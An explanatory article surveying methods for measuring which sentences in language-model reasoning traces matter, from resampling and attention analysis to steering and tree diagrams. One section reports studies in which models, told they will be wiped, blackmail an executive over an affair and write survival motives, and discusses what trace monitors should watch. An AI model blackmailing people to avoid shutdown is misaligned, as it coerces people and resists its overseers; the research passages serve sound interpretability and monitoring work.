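The links help explain the last third of this trace, which ends in a wrong answer. The model counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets a difference of 89 instead of 90. It then remarks that this seems "quite a large difference", which raises the chance of a sentence announcing a full recheck by 0.32. But it later rechecks a single column, the hundreds place, which it had already counted correctly. That recheck raises the chance of the closing statement of the answer by 0.41, a large effect by this measure, but it doesn't correct the error in the units place.

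### When a removed idea comes back

If a researcher removes S4 from the 360 example, the model may list two more pairs and then switch to prime factors anyway. In that case the answer stays the same, so S4 scores close to zero, even though the idea in S4 still produced the answer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea each time it returns. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning. Suppose the model turns to prime factors two pairs later, but after a second removal it lists pairs to the end. S4 has then survived one removal.

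They also define a stricter importance score. It has the same form as counterfactual importance, but it uses only rollouts in which the replacement differs from the original sentence and nothing similar appears anywhere later:

strict importance(S) = KL( answers when the idea in S never returns ‖ answers when S stays )

They tested both measures on a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025). The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle Johnson will wipe Alex at five o'clock and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair. Their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

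Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 rollouts for every sentence. These models are far larger than the two in the mathematics study and include a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a later version of R1. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four removals. Their strict importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, less than the 0.006 that would result if one of two possible answers went from 70% to 65%. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. But all the sentence types were about equally important by the ordinary counterfactual score, so the finding depends on using the strict score.

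That score is less reliable for sentences that state a plan. The model has to write the threat somewhere in order to blackmail, so a rollout in which it never again writes anything like "threaten to expose the affair" will seldom end in blackmail. Selecting only such rollouts almost guarantees a large effect. For sentences about self-preservation, the same selection makes the small effect more convincing, because the model blackmails about as often even when it never mentions its survival again.

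A survival motive could play a part even when no sentence states it, because the prompt still describes the wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its goals. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. For people who monitor traces, the result suggests looking first at sentences where a model identifies leverage over someone or forms a plan, since these seem to be a better guide than a declared motive.

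### Inserted text and the model's own text

Resampling is also relevant to an older kind of experiment, in which researchers write a sentence themselves, insert it into a trace and see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model would plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or from whistleblowing, their term for exposing someone's secrets. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

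Off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the model carried out the behaviour. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The next table shows the effect on the text immediately after the insertion. Each cell gives the share of insertions that the model ignored, then the share after which it changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH problems |
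|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26% / 64% | 26% / 71% | 24% / 50% |
| Handwritten | 25% / 65% | 14% / 79% | 9% / 65% |
| Same model, other context | 28% / 62% | 18% / 78% | 23% / 49% |
| Resampled at that point | 11% / 67% | 7% / 87% | 32% / 55% |

In the blackmail scenario, foreign sentences changed the immediate plan nearly as often as resampled ones, but had little effect on the outcome. The model seems to deviate and then return to its earlier course, much as removed ideas reappear.

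In mathematics the contrast is weaker and partly reversed. The model ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a change of strategy does. These results are a reason not to dismiss every experiment with inserted text, but in scenarios about decisions such experiments can make a model's reasoning look less influential than it is.

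Some of the difference may also come from how specific the sentences are. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" is vague, while a sentence the model writes at that point, such as "However, that's speculative", refers to a particular idea it has just written.

### Hints that the trace never mentions

A model's answer can also depend on something it leaves out of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and added a remark that a professor favoured a wrong option. They kept 40 questions where this hint made the model choose that option at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

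They then removed the hint from the question, attached the first sentence of the trace, and had the model finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. This separates the influence of the hint itself from that of the text the model wrote with the hint present.

The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted portion grew, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint accepted the transplanted reasoning and didn't immediately backtrack. Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They conclude that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. They call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with the view that the model settles on an answer first and then invents an argument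 for it.

Some of the gradual rise would occur even without a hint. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the potential of a partial trace as the chance that the model will complete it correctly. It proves that, among traces that end correctly, this chance rises on average with every token. The same holds for any other answer, among the traces that end in that answer. Suppose a model has an even chance of ending in B, and its next sentence will either raise that chance to 80% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. Four-fifths of the traces that end in B contain the favourable sentence. Selecting only the traces that end in B is therefore enough to raise the average chance after that sentence from 50% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

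All 40 transplanted traces ended in the hinted answer, so this selection applies to them too, although a different prompt produced them. Unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would make a useful comparison. If they showed the same slow climb, the shape of the curve would be weak evidence about hints. But the selection doesn't explain away the finding that the text itself carries the bias. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* repeats the transplant with two smaller models as recipients and finds that the bias carries over between model families. This is compatible with the weak effect of foreign sentences, because here the recipient gets a long, coherent passage and has no earlier plan of its own to return to.

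A study of job applications in *Thought Branches* supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to invite a candidate to an interview, based on résumés that were identical except for names suggesting a different gender and ethnicity. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version and resampled once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the chance of a "yes". This method spreads the computing over many traces rather than concentrating it on one.

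The model wrote somewhat different sentences when the name on a résumé suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man, and the differences tended to match the direction of the bias (a correlation of 0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

The résumé data also show why a sentence's effect can differ from what its wording suggests. When "Therefore, the answer is no" appears, the final answer is "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already settled the answer. "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview for four of the eight résumés, even though describing a candidate as too senior generally lowered it. One possible reason is that the model had already lowered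 the chance a sentence earlier, when it noted how senior the person was, and "maybe" then made a yes slightly more likely.

### Other subjects and larger models

The ranking of sentence types changes with the subject. In *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated the method on invented criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran 100 rollouts for each of 18 cases in which the verdict varied from run to run. Replacing certain sentences shifted the verdicts by 40 to 100 percentage points. Most of these sentences recalled facts of the case, and few were plans or expressions of doubt.

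They suspect that the task explains the difference, since reaching a verdict requires weighing many facts, while solving a math problem requires taking steps in the right order. That is plausible, but their traces also contained many factual sentences. If most sentences recall facts, most influential sentences may too, even if a typical plan matters more than a typical fact. The work was a five-day training project, so its evidence is stronger for the finding that a larger model has influential sentences than for the finding that facts matter more than plans in law.

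Forced answers are also more informative in these cases than in mathematics, because a model can lean towards a verdict at any point in the trace but can't lean towards 419,430 before doing the multiplication. When JeaniceK and colleagues interrupted a smaller model after each sentence and asked for a verdict, its leaning shifted with the evidence. A sentence about the large quantity of drugs pushed it towards "guilty", and the next sentence, which gave the defendant's innocent explanation for his scales and bags, brought it back to neutral.

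In decisions about safety, written changes of mind often don't affect the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) samples four traces for each of 500 prompts and has three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neither. Where the leaning changes, it compares responses generated from the text before the change with those generated from the text after it. Between 72.8% and 76.6% of the changes came when the outcome was already fixed.

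The selection of problems may explain why this result seems to conflict with the high scores for doubt and backtracking in mathematics. The safety prompts were a random sample from two pools, and the model's decision on many of them may never have been in question. The mathematics problems were ones that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and a change of approach is most likely to change the answer on problems like these.

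Other researchers now look for one kind of influential sentence. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) use counterfactual analysis to find the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a user's incorrect suggestion. This goal is more modest than ranking every sentence function, and it doesn't require the ranking to hold from one subject to another.

### How far to trust the scores

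The evidence that plans and doubts matter most in mathematics comes from ten problems and two models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters. Both models worked on the same ten problems, so the results show that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model, but not whether it holds for other problems. The work on blackmail extends the method to much larger models, but with different sentence types and a different kind of outcome.

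All the filtered scores also depend on embeddings. A small embedding model may place "that gives 19 bits" very close to "that gives 20 bits" because the sentences share almost all their words, and the filter would then discard a replacement that reverses the conclusion. The filter may also treat a change of wording as a change of meaning. The first error would mostly affect calculations, where a single digit can decide the answer, so it could lower their scores and exaggerate the advantage of plans.

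*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling takes a lot of compute and isn't "local", meaning that it studies what the model might have written rather than how the existing text came about. It also says the method gives no links between individual sentences, which overlooks the sentence-to-sentence scores described above. The point about locality is fair, but which approach is better depends on the question. Resampling is needed to find where a model's decision could have gone differently, whereas tracing a particular error to the earlier lines that produced it requires studying the text as it stands.

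The hardest problem is an answer with several sufficient causes. In the 360 example, the model reaches 24 by prime factors in S6 and by counting pairs in S9. If either sentence is replaced, the other can still lead to 24, so both may score near zero, although the model might fail if it lost both. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such cases. Testing sentences in pairs would help, but a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, which would require about a million rollouts at 100 per pair. *Local Causal Attribution* instead hides sentences from the model, in combination if needed, and measures the effect on the existing text without generating any more. This takes much less compute, but the model has to read a trace with sentences missing, which it would not have written.

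## Does the model use every step it writes?

Resampling shows whether a trace would have ended differently without a given sentence, but not whether the model uses the sentence once it is there. To test that, researchers damage a step, hide it from the rest of the trace, or measure what happens inside the model as it reads.

### Altering the numbers in a step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025, revised in 2026 to cover newer models), Zhao, Sun and colleagues test whether a model uses a step by changing the numbers in it. They add a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3 to each number in a sentence and leave the wording alone. They then cut the trace after that sentence, add the cue "The final result is", and measure the probability of the answer the model gives after its full trace. If changing the numbers changes that probability, the model was relying on them.

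A single comparison of this kind would miss a sentence that repeats something from earlier in the trace. Zhao and colleagues therefore make the comparison again after altering the numbers in all the preceding sentences. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two changes, ignoring their signs:

score(S) = ½ × ( |change in probability, earlier steps intact| + |change in probability, earlier steps altered| )

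In the 360 example, S9 counts 12 pairs of divisors and gets 24 again. The model might give 24 a probability of 0.95 after the original S9, and 0.90 after an altered S9 that counts 11 pairs and gets 22. The change is only 0.05 because 24 still appears in S6. If S1 to S8 are altered too, so that S6 ends in 26, the original S9 is the only sentence left with the right number. The probability of 24 might then be 0.40 with the original S9 and 0.10 with the altered version, a change of 0.30. The score would be the average of the two changes, (0.05 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.175.

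Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores close to zero. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps score 0.005 or less. The share is about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which has the highest average score of the eight models compared. High scores are rare. For a 7-billion-parameter relative of R1 working on AIME problems, the average score is about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3.

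Most of the low-scoring steps are calculations. But calculations are also the most common kind of sentence, making up about a third of the traces that Bogdan and colleagues labelled, so this doesn't mean they are especially likely to be decorative. Some checks score low too. In one trace, the model calculates that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10 inches, or about 4.14. It then writes "Wait", works out the same expression to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005.

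If the low-scoring steps contribute nothing, deleting them should not lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the MATH traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy dropped little when they removed up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring, but it fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring.

They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732, so the reduction is about a third.) On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its traces shrank from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Shorter traces alone are unlikely to explain such a large gain in accuracy, so the training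 may have changed more than the traces' length.

### Does "no effect" mean "not used"?

The True-Thinking Score relies on forced answers, so it gives low scores to plans such as S4 ("This is slow, so I'll use the prime factors instead"). When a step contains no numbers, as here, Zhao and colleagues delete the whole sentence. An answer forced at that point would be a guess with or without S4, so S4 would count as decorative. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher, and this weakness would produce the same pattern. It would help to know how many of the low-scoring steps come before the first candidate answer.

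Changing a number also leaves much of a sentence's content unchanged. S6 contains a rule (add one to each exponent and multiply) and a result. If an altered S6 reads "5·2·3 = 26", the model can still take the rule from it, apply it to the factorisation in S5, and answer 24. The two versions would then have the same effect, so S6 would score near zero even though the model relied on it.

Alternatively, the model may read an altered step closely and reject it. In one of the paper's examples, a trace simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Replacing 1 − sin² x in the check with −2 sin⁵ x, which makes no sense there, changed the probability of cot x by less than a hundred-billionth. The score would be the same whether the model skipped the check or recognised the nonsense and kept its answer.

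Small effects could also add up. In a trace of 144 sentences, 60% is 86 sentences, and 86 effects of 0.005 could together move a probability by 0.43. The pruning test is good evidence that they mostly don't add up this way. But pruning happens after the trace is complete, when removing S4 does no harm because S5 and S6 already exist. So the test shows that the model can get its answer from half the text, but not whether it could have found the answer by writing only that half. The training experiment comes closer to answering this, because the model had to write the shorter traces itself.

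The most direct evidence that models ignore some steps comes from correct checks. Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps of some traces, left a low-scoring check intact, and picked out the cases in which the model followed the earlier errors to a wrong answer. The check was correct, so the model can't have been rejecting a mistake. Because they selected these cases, the result shows that models sometimes ignore a correct check, but not how often.

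### Steps written after the model has settled on an answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examine the model's internal computations without changing the trace. At every layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and a technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers.

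At the end of each step, Li, Yang and colleagues use the logit lens to estimate the probability the model gives the correct answer. They treat the model as committed to that answer when the probability is above 0.3. A program separately checks whether the correct answer has appeared in the text yet. Across nine open models and seven sets of questions, the two measures agree on an average of 61.9% of steps.

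Li, Yang and colleagues sort the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58% of 168,302 detections, is the "confabulated step", where the two measures disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The researchers then examined 1,704 of these steps, from 314 traces, and found that the committed answer never changed during them. They argue that genuine checking would have led to a revision at least occasionally.

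The way the study selected the steps nearly guarantees this result. The answer's average probability during these steps was 0.851, which left about 0.15 for all the alternatives together, so a change of less than 0.02 can't put one of them in the lead. There were about five flagged steps per trace, and even five such drops in a row would leave the answer at about 0.75. A check that made the model revise its answer would have moved the probability much further, so the study would not have flagged it as confabulated. The finding therefore can't show that checks never lead to revisions.

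The definition allows changes of up to 0.02, but 90.1% of the flagged steps changed the probability by less than 0.001. However, a successful check of an answer that the model already favours could change the probability just as little.

Matching text is also a crude way to decide when a trace has reached its answer. If the model in the 360 example had kept listing pairs, it would have written 15 × 24, and the program would have counted 24 as found. The internal measure can then be low while the text appears to contain the answer, and such a step can meet the definition of a confabulated step. These cases may be common. By the study's estimate, 85% of confabulated steps are in traces where the model did not commit to its answer at least two steps before the text reached it. Most confabulated steps therefore can't be part of a long stretch written after an early commitment.

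The internal measure can also miss things. In one problem about a minimum value, the model derives the bound of 16 in one step and writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16" in the next. The logit lens gives the answer a probability of 0.00 after the derivation and 1.00 after the conclusion. The lens seems to have detected the model stating the answer rather than working it out.

Two further experiments depend less on the definition. In the first, Li, Yang and colleagues cut 2,088 traces at a flagged step and forced an answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same traces one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut them at random. However, they cut each trace at the flagged step where the correct answer was most probable, which favours that cut over the others. The advantage over nearby cuts was about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles,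 but there was no measurable difference on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond, the two sets closest to the problems in most other studies of traces.

In the second experiment, they kept the whole trace but replaced the flagged step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This is the study's best evidence that the final answer doesn't depend on the flagged text. But the model lost little accuracy whichever step they replaced, probably because one damaged step matters little when the rest of the trace is intact.

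### Attention heads and the sentences they favour

Attention offers another way to look for the steps a model uses. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, has 40 heads in each of its 48 layers, or 1,920 in total.

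Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that keep returning to a few sentences. For each head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from the sentences at least four places after it, which leaves out the attention that sentences get from close neighbours. To find the heads that concentrate on a few sentences, they calculated the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

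kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (score − mean)²]²

The kurtosis would be about 98 if one sentence in a hundred received all of a head's attention, and 1 if half the sentences shared it equally. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

Whether a head is a receiver head seems fairly stable across problems. Each head's kurtosis, calculated separately on two halves of the problems, had a correlation of 0.67 between the halves. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tend to focus attention on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though this is less striking given that randomly chosen heads already have a correlation of 0.45.

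Plans, expressions of doubt and checks get the most attention from receiver heads, while calculations get little. Plans and doubts also score high on resampling, but checks score low. A check may therefore get a lot of attention from later text without often changing the answer. Position complicates this comparison, because early sentences compete with fewer others for attention and late sentences are closer to the text that attends to them. Bogdan and colleagues correct for these effects only by leaving out close neighbours.

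To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, researchers switched these heads off on 32 MATH problems and ran each problem 16 times. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. With every head working, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

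Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference. The gap between receiver heads and other heads was clear only when 512 were switched off, more than a quarter of the total, and by then the model was badly damaged in either case. So receiver heads probably matter somewhat more than others. But the experiment doesn't test the sentences these heads attend to most, which could still be unimportant.

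It is also unclear whether training for reasoning strengthens this pattern. The sentences that receiver heads attend to most get 1.8 times as much attention from those heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as in its base model, but Bogdan and colleagues found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Hiding a sentence from the rest of the trace

A high attention weight doesn't prove that the information changed anything. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also use attention suppression, in which they stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. The model reads the same trace again without generating new text, and they compare the probabilities of its tokens with the original ones:

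effect(i → j) = average, over the tokens in sentence j, of log KL( probabilities with i hidden ‖ probabilities with i visible )

In the problem about the binary digits of 66666, this method links sentence 12, a plan to check the first answer of 20, to sentence 43, where the new method gives 19. Sentence 43 has a strong link to sentence 65, a question about why the two answers differ. Sentence 12 is also linked to sentence 66, which attributes the difference to leading zeros. Together, these links trace how the model corrected itself across more than fifty sentences.

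Suppression measures only direct effects. In the 360 example, the model might take the final 24 in S10 from S9. Hiding S6 would then barely affect S10, even if the model had needed the number in S6 to write S9. Resampling includes indirect effects because the model regenerates everything after the cut. Suppression also makes the model read a trace with part of it missing.

Bogdan and colleagues compared both attention methods with resampling, using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Sentences that get more attention from receiver heads tend to have larger effects on later sentences when resampled, with an average correlation of 0.22. For suppression, the correlation across pairs of sentences averages 0.20 and is positive in 19 of 20 traces. The average rises to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

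These correlations are consistent but weak. With a correlation of 0.20, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Those are fair reasons not to expect a perfect match, but a correlation this low means one method can't replace the other for judging a particular sentence.

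Lee and colleagues tested whether pairs of steps with high suppression scores were the ones linked in *ReasoningFlow*, where links record the earlier steps that each step builds on according to the text. They calculated the scores for two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME and GPQA Diamond questions. For both models and both sets of questions, the scores identified links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest steps before it.

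A language model annotated most of the links, and its mistakes could make a measure seem less accurate than it is. To check this, Lee and colleagues examined 30 pairs that had some of the highest suppression scores but no link. The annotation was wrong in 7 of them. In the other 23, the steps had only an indirect connection in the text or none, so annotation errors explain only a minority of the mismatches.

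Lee and colleagues conclude that dependencies inside the model differ from those in the text, but suppression scores may instead mostly reflect how close two steps are. Distance could also explain part of the 0.20 correlation with resampling, since a sentence may have more effect on its neighbours by either method. Comparing only pairs that are the same distance apart would show how much of the correlation remains. Until then, a high suppression score between neighbouring sentences is weak evidence of a logical connection, though a strong link across fifty sentences is harder to explain by distance.

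### Steering a model to backtrack or to use a step

Researchers can also change the hidden states directly. They collect hidden states from examples with and without some behaviour, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, and adding it to the hidden states while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely.

*Thought Anchors* and similar studies find backtracking in the text, but steering vectors can also trigger it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) takes vectors from a base model and adds them to the reasoning model trained from it, which then backtracks more often. The study measures backtracking by how often the model writes "Wait", so the vectors might only make that word more likely. To test this, the study converts the vectors into token probabilities and finds that the base-model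 vectors don't favour backtracking words. Vectors from later layers do, but they are less effective at causing backtracking. The result supports the view, described in a survey by Hu and colleagues, that training for reasoning uses patterns the base model already had.

Confidence also affects whether a model backtracks. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that, in every model tested, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" comes just after a proposed answer in the middle of the trace at least half the time. Steering along a direction for confidence or a direction for commitment to an answer changes the probability of such a word. The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. The model may therefore represent being sure of an answer separately from being ready to stop.

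Zhao and colleagues computed a vector to represent whether the model uses a step, by averaging the hidden states of steps with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9 and subtracting the average for steps with a score of zero. When the model answers correctly despite a step with altered numbers, adding the vector should make it use that step and answer incorrectly. Subtracting the vector should make the model ignore an altered step that had led it to a wrong answer, and so answer correctly. The table shows how often the answer flipped on AIME problems, using the best layer for each method. The vectors came from a different set of competition problems.

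| Model | Right to wrong: vector | Right to wrong: random vector | Wrong to right: vector | Wrong to right: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 1.5% | 53.6% | 21.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.0% | 2.5% | 47.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 39.0% | 6.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

The evidence that the model can be made to use a bad step is more convincing, because random vectors almost never had the same effect. It would be stronger if the wrong answers followed from the altered numbers, but any wrong answer counted as a flip. Making the model ignore a step depends less on the specific vector. A random vector rescued 76.5% of Nemotron's answers, so almost any disturbance of a misleading step may be enough to stop its effect.

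Zhao and colleagues also added the vector to the tokens of correct checks that models had not used, and the models then corrected up to 51% of their wrong answers. The text of the checks stayed the same, so whether a model uses a written check depends partly on its internal state.

The effects of removing a direction are harder to interpret. Li, Yang and colleagues removed the direction for the correct answer's token from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On a set of planning puzzles, this changed whether the answer was right in 11 of 20 cases. But the model sometimes produced only repeated fragments of the answer word, so some of the changes may have come from damage to its ability to write the answer. Those changes would be weak evidence of when it had settled on one.

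### What each measure can answer

These measures can disagree about a step without any of them being wrong, because each one answers a different question.

| Measure | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| True-Thinking Score | The numbers in a step, or the whole step if it has none | Does an answer forced right after the step depend on what was changed? |
| Answer probability from the logit lens | Nothing | Is the model already inclined to give the correct answer at this point? |
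| Replacing a step with unrelated text | The whole step, with the rest of the trace intact | Can the model still reach the answer from the other steps? |
| Receiver heads | Nothing | Which sentences get concentrated attention from later text? |
| Attention suppression | Later tokens' access to a sentence | Does the wording of a later sentence depend directly on this one? |
| Steering vector | The hidden states | Can a particular internal pattern make the model backtrack, or use or ignore a step? |

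## How can a trace be drawn as a tree or graph?

Researchers draw traces as graphs to compare them as wholes. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines between them, called edges. A node can stand for a sentence, a longer stretch of text or an intermediate result. Most edges have an arrow pointing from an earlier node to one that comes after it or builds on it.

A tree is a graph with one starting node, the root, in which every other node has exactly one parent. Where a node has several children, each child begins a branch. In a directed acyclic graph, a node may have several parents, but following the arrows from any node never leads back to it.

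### Two drawings of the 360 example

As a search tree, the trace about the divisors of 360 looks like this:

- How many divisors has 360? (S1)
  - List the pairs: 1 × 360, 2 × 180, 3 × 120 (S2, S3)
    - 12 pairs, so 24 (S9)
  - Use the prime factors: 2³·3²·5 (S4, S5)
    - 4·3·2 = 24 (S6)

The model starts on the first branch, drops it at S4 and follows the second branch to 24. The check in S7 and S8 adds no node, because it only revisits the factorisation. In S9, the model returns to the first branch and finishes it.

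The other drawing is a dependency graph, with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences that build on it. S5 leads to S6 and also to S8, which multiplies the factors back together. S2 leads to S3 and, much later, to S9, which returns to the idea of pairs. S6 and S9 both lead to S10, so S10 has two parents and the drawing can't be a tree.

The tree shows which approaches the model tried and where it left them, while the graph shows which steps the answer depends on. Drawing either one requires judgements that the text doesn't settle. S3 lists only three of the twelve pairs, so S9 may build on that list, which would make S3 part of the answer's support, or start afresh, which would make S3 a dead end. The failed-step fraction, the share of steps on abandoned branches, is uncertain too, because the model abandoned this branch and later revived it.

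### Trees of approaches

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, turn traces into trees with a tool called LCoT2Tree. It relies on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, and works in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 writes a sketch of the solution, a numbered list of the necessary steps without dead ends or rechecks.
2. A program cuts the trace into thoughts at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
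3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. DeepSeek-V3 labels each thought as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying, compared with the thought before it.
5. A program builds the tree.

A rule in the last stage determines where the tree branches. If a new thought belongs to a later step of the sketch than the latest node, it becomes that node's child. Otherwise, the program starts a branch from the most recent node at the step before the new thought's. For example, if a thought about step 2 follows one about step 5, it becomes a child of the latest node at step 1.

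In the 360 example, "Wait" in S7 is the only cue word, so the program would split the trace into two thoughts, S1–S6 and S7–S10. The sketch would probably have two steps, the factorisation and the multiplication. The first thought covers both steps, and the second returns to the factorisation, so it starts a new branch at the root. The tree would then have two branches, one for the solution and one for its check, and the abandoned list would not appear. A branch in LCoT2Tree means only that the text returned to an earlier stage of the solution, whether to try something else, to check or to repeat.

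The trees differ by subject and by model. Jiang and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which makes predictions by passing information along the edges of a graph, to tell which test set a trace came from. For one 32-billion-parameter relative of R1, it separated MATH from GPQA traces with 83.5% accuracy, while trace length alone gave 50.5%, about chance. On MATH problems, it distinguished this model's traces from Grok 3 Mini's 93.2% of the time, but from those of R1, its teacher, only 67.9% of the time. But the tool splits Grok's traces at extra words, including "Now" and "Let's check", so some of the difference from Grok may come from the splitting rule.

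*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace in two layers. The first is a tree in which each node is a partial solution and its parent is a result that it needs. The second lists the model's moves between nodes in order and labels each one as calculation, verification or backtracking. Gemini 2.5 Pro produces the tree first and then the list of moves.

This method would produce a tree close to the one for 360 above, along with a list of seven moves. The model calculates the first pairs, backtracks to the question, calculates the factorisation, calculates 24, returns to the factorisation to verify it, backtracks to the pairs and calculates 24 again. The two solutions are four edges apart in the tree. The "jump distance" is the average distance between successive solutions. It is small when a model tries variants of one idea and large when it switches between unrelated ones.

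Zeng and colleagues used MATH-500 and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 3, 11, 11 and 12, one solution is (3 − 11/11) × 12. R1 and Grok 3 Mini had similar accuracy, but R1 explored more widely, while Grok tried fewer solutions, made shorter jumps and succeeded on a larger share of its attempts.

On the Game of 24, reasoning models and the general models they were developed from succeeded on about the same share of attempts. The reasoning models did better overall because they made more attempts, and more varied ones. Reinforcement learning lengthened models' jumps when they trained on the Game of 24 and shortened them when they trained on MATH problems.

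A smaller model trained on R1's traces picked up R1's pattern of moves more than the shape of its trees. On MATH-500, the similarity of its moves to R1's rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but the similarity of its trees rose only from 0.715 to 0.728. Tree similarity rose more on the Game of 24, from 0.36 to 0.43.

In a test on 82 traces, Gemini's trees and moves matched the correct ones with a similarity of about 0.94. The researchers had designed the trees first, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning to fit them and corrected the text by hand. Gemini was therefore recovering a structure from text that it had largely written itself, which is probably easier than reading another model's trace. On real MATH-500 traces, human reviewers accepted 81% of Gemini's first drawings for R1 and 80% for QwQ-32B.

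### Graphs of what each step builds on

Lee and colleagues draw the dependencies between steps instead. Every edge runs from an earlier step to a later one, so the graph can't contain a loop. They use 14 types of edge, in four groups.

| What the edge shows | Edge types | Example from the 360 trace |
|---|---|---|
| How a step comes about | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | S5 → S6 (infer) |
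| What leads to a plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | S2 → S4 (backtrack) |
| What a comment judges | positive, negative, uncertain | S3 → S4 (negative) |
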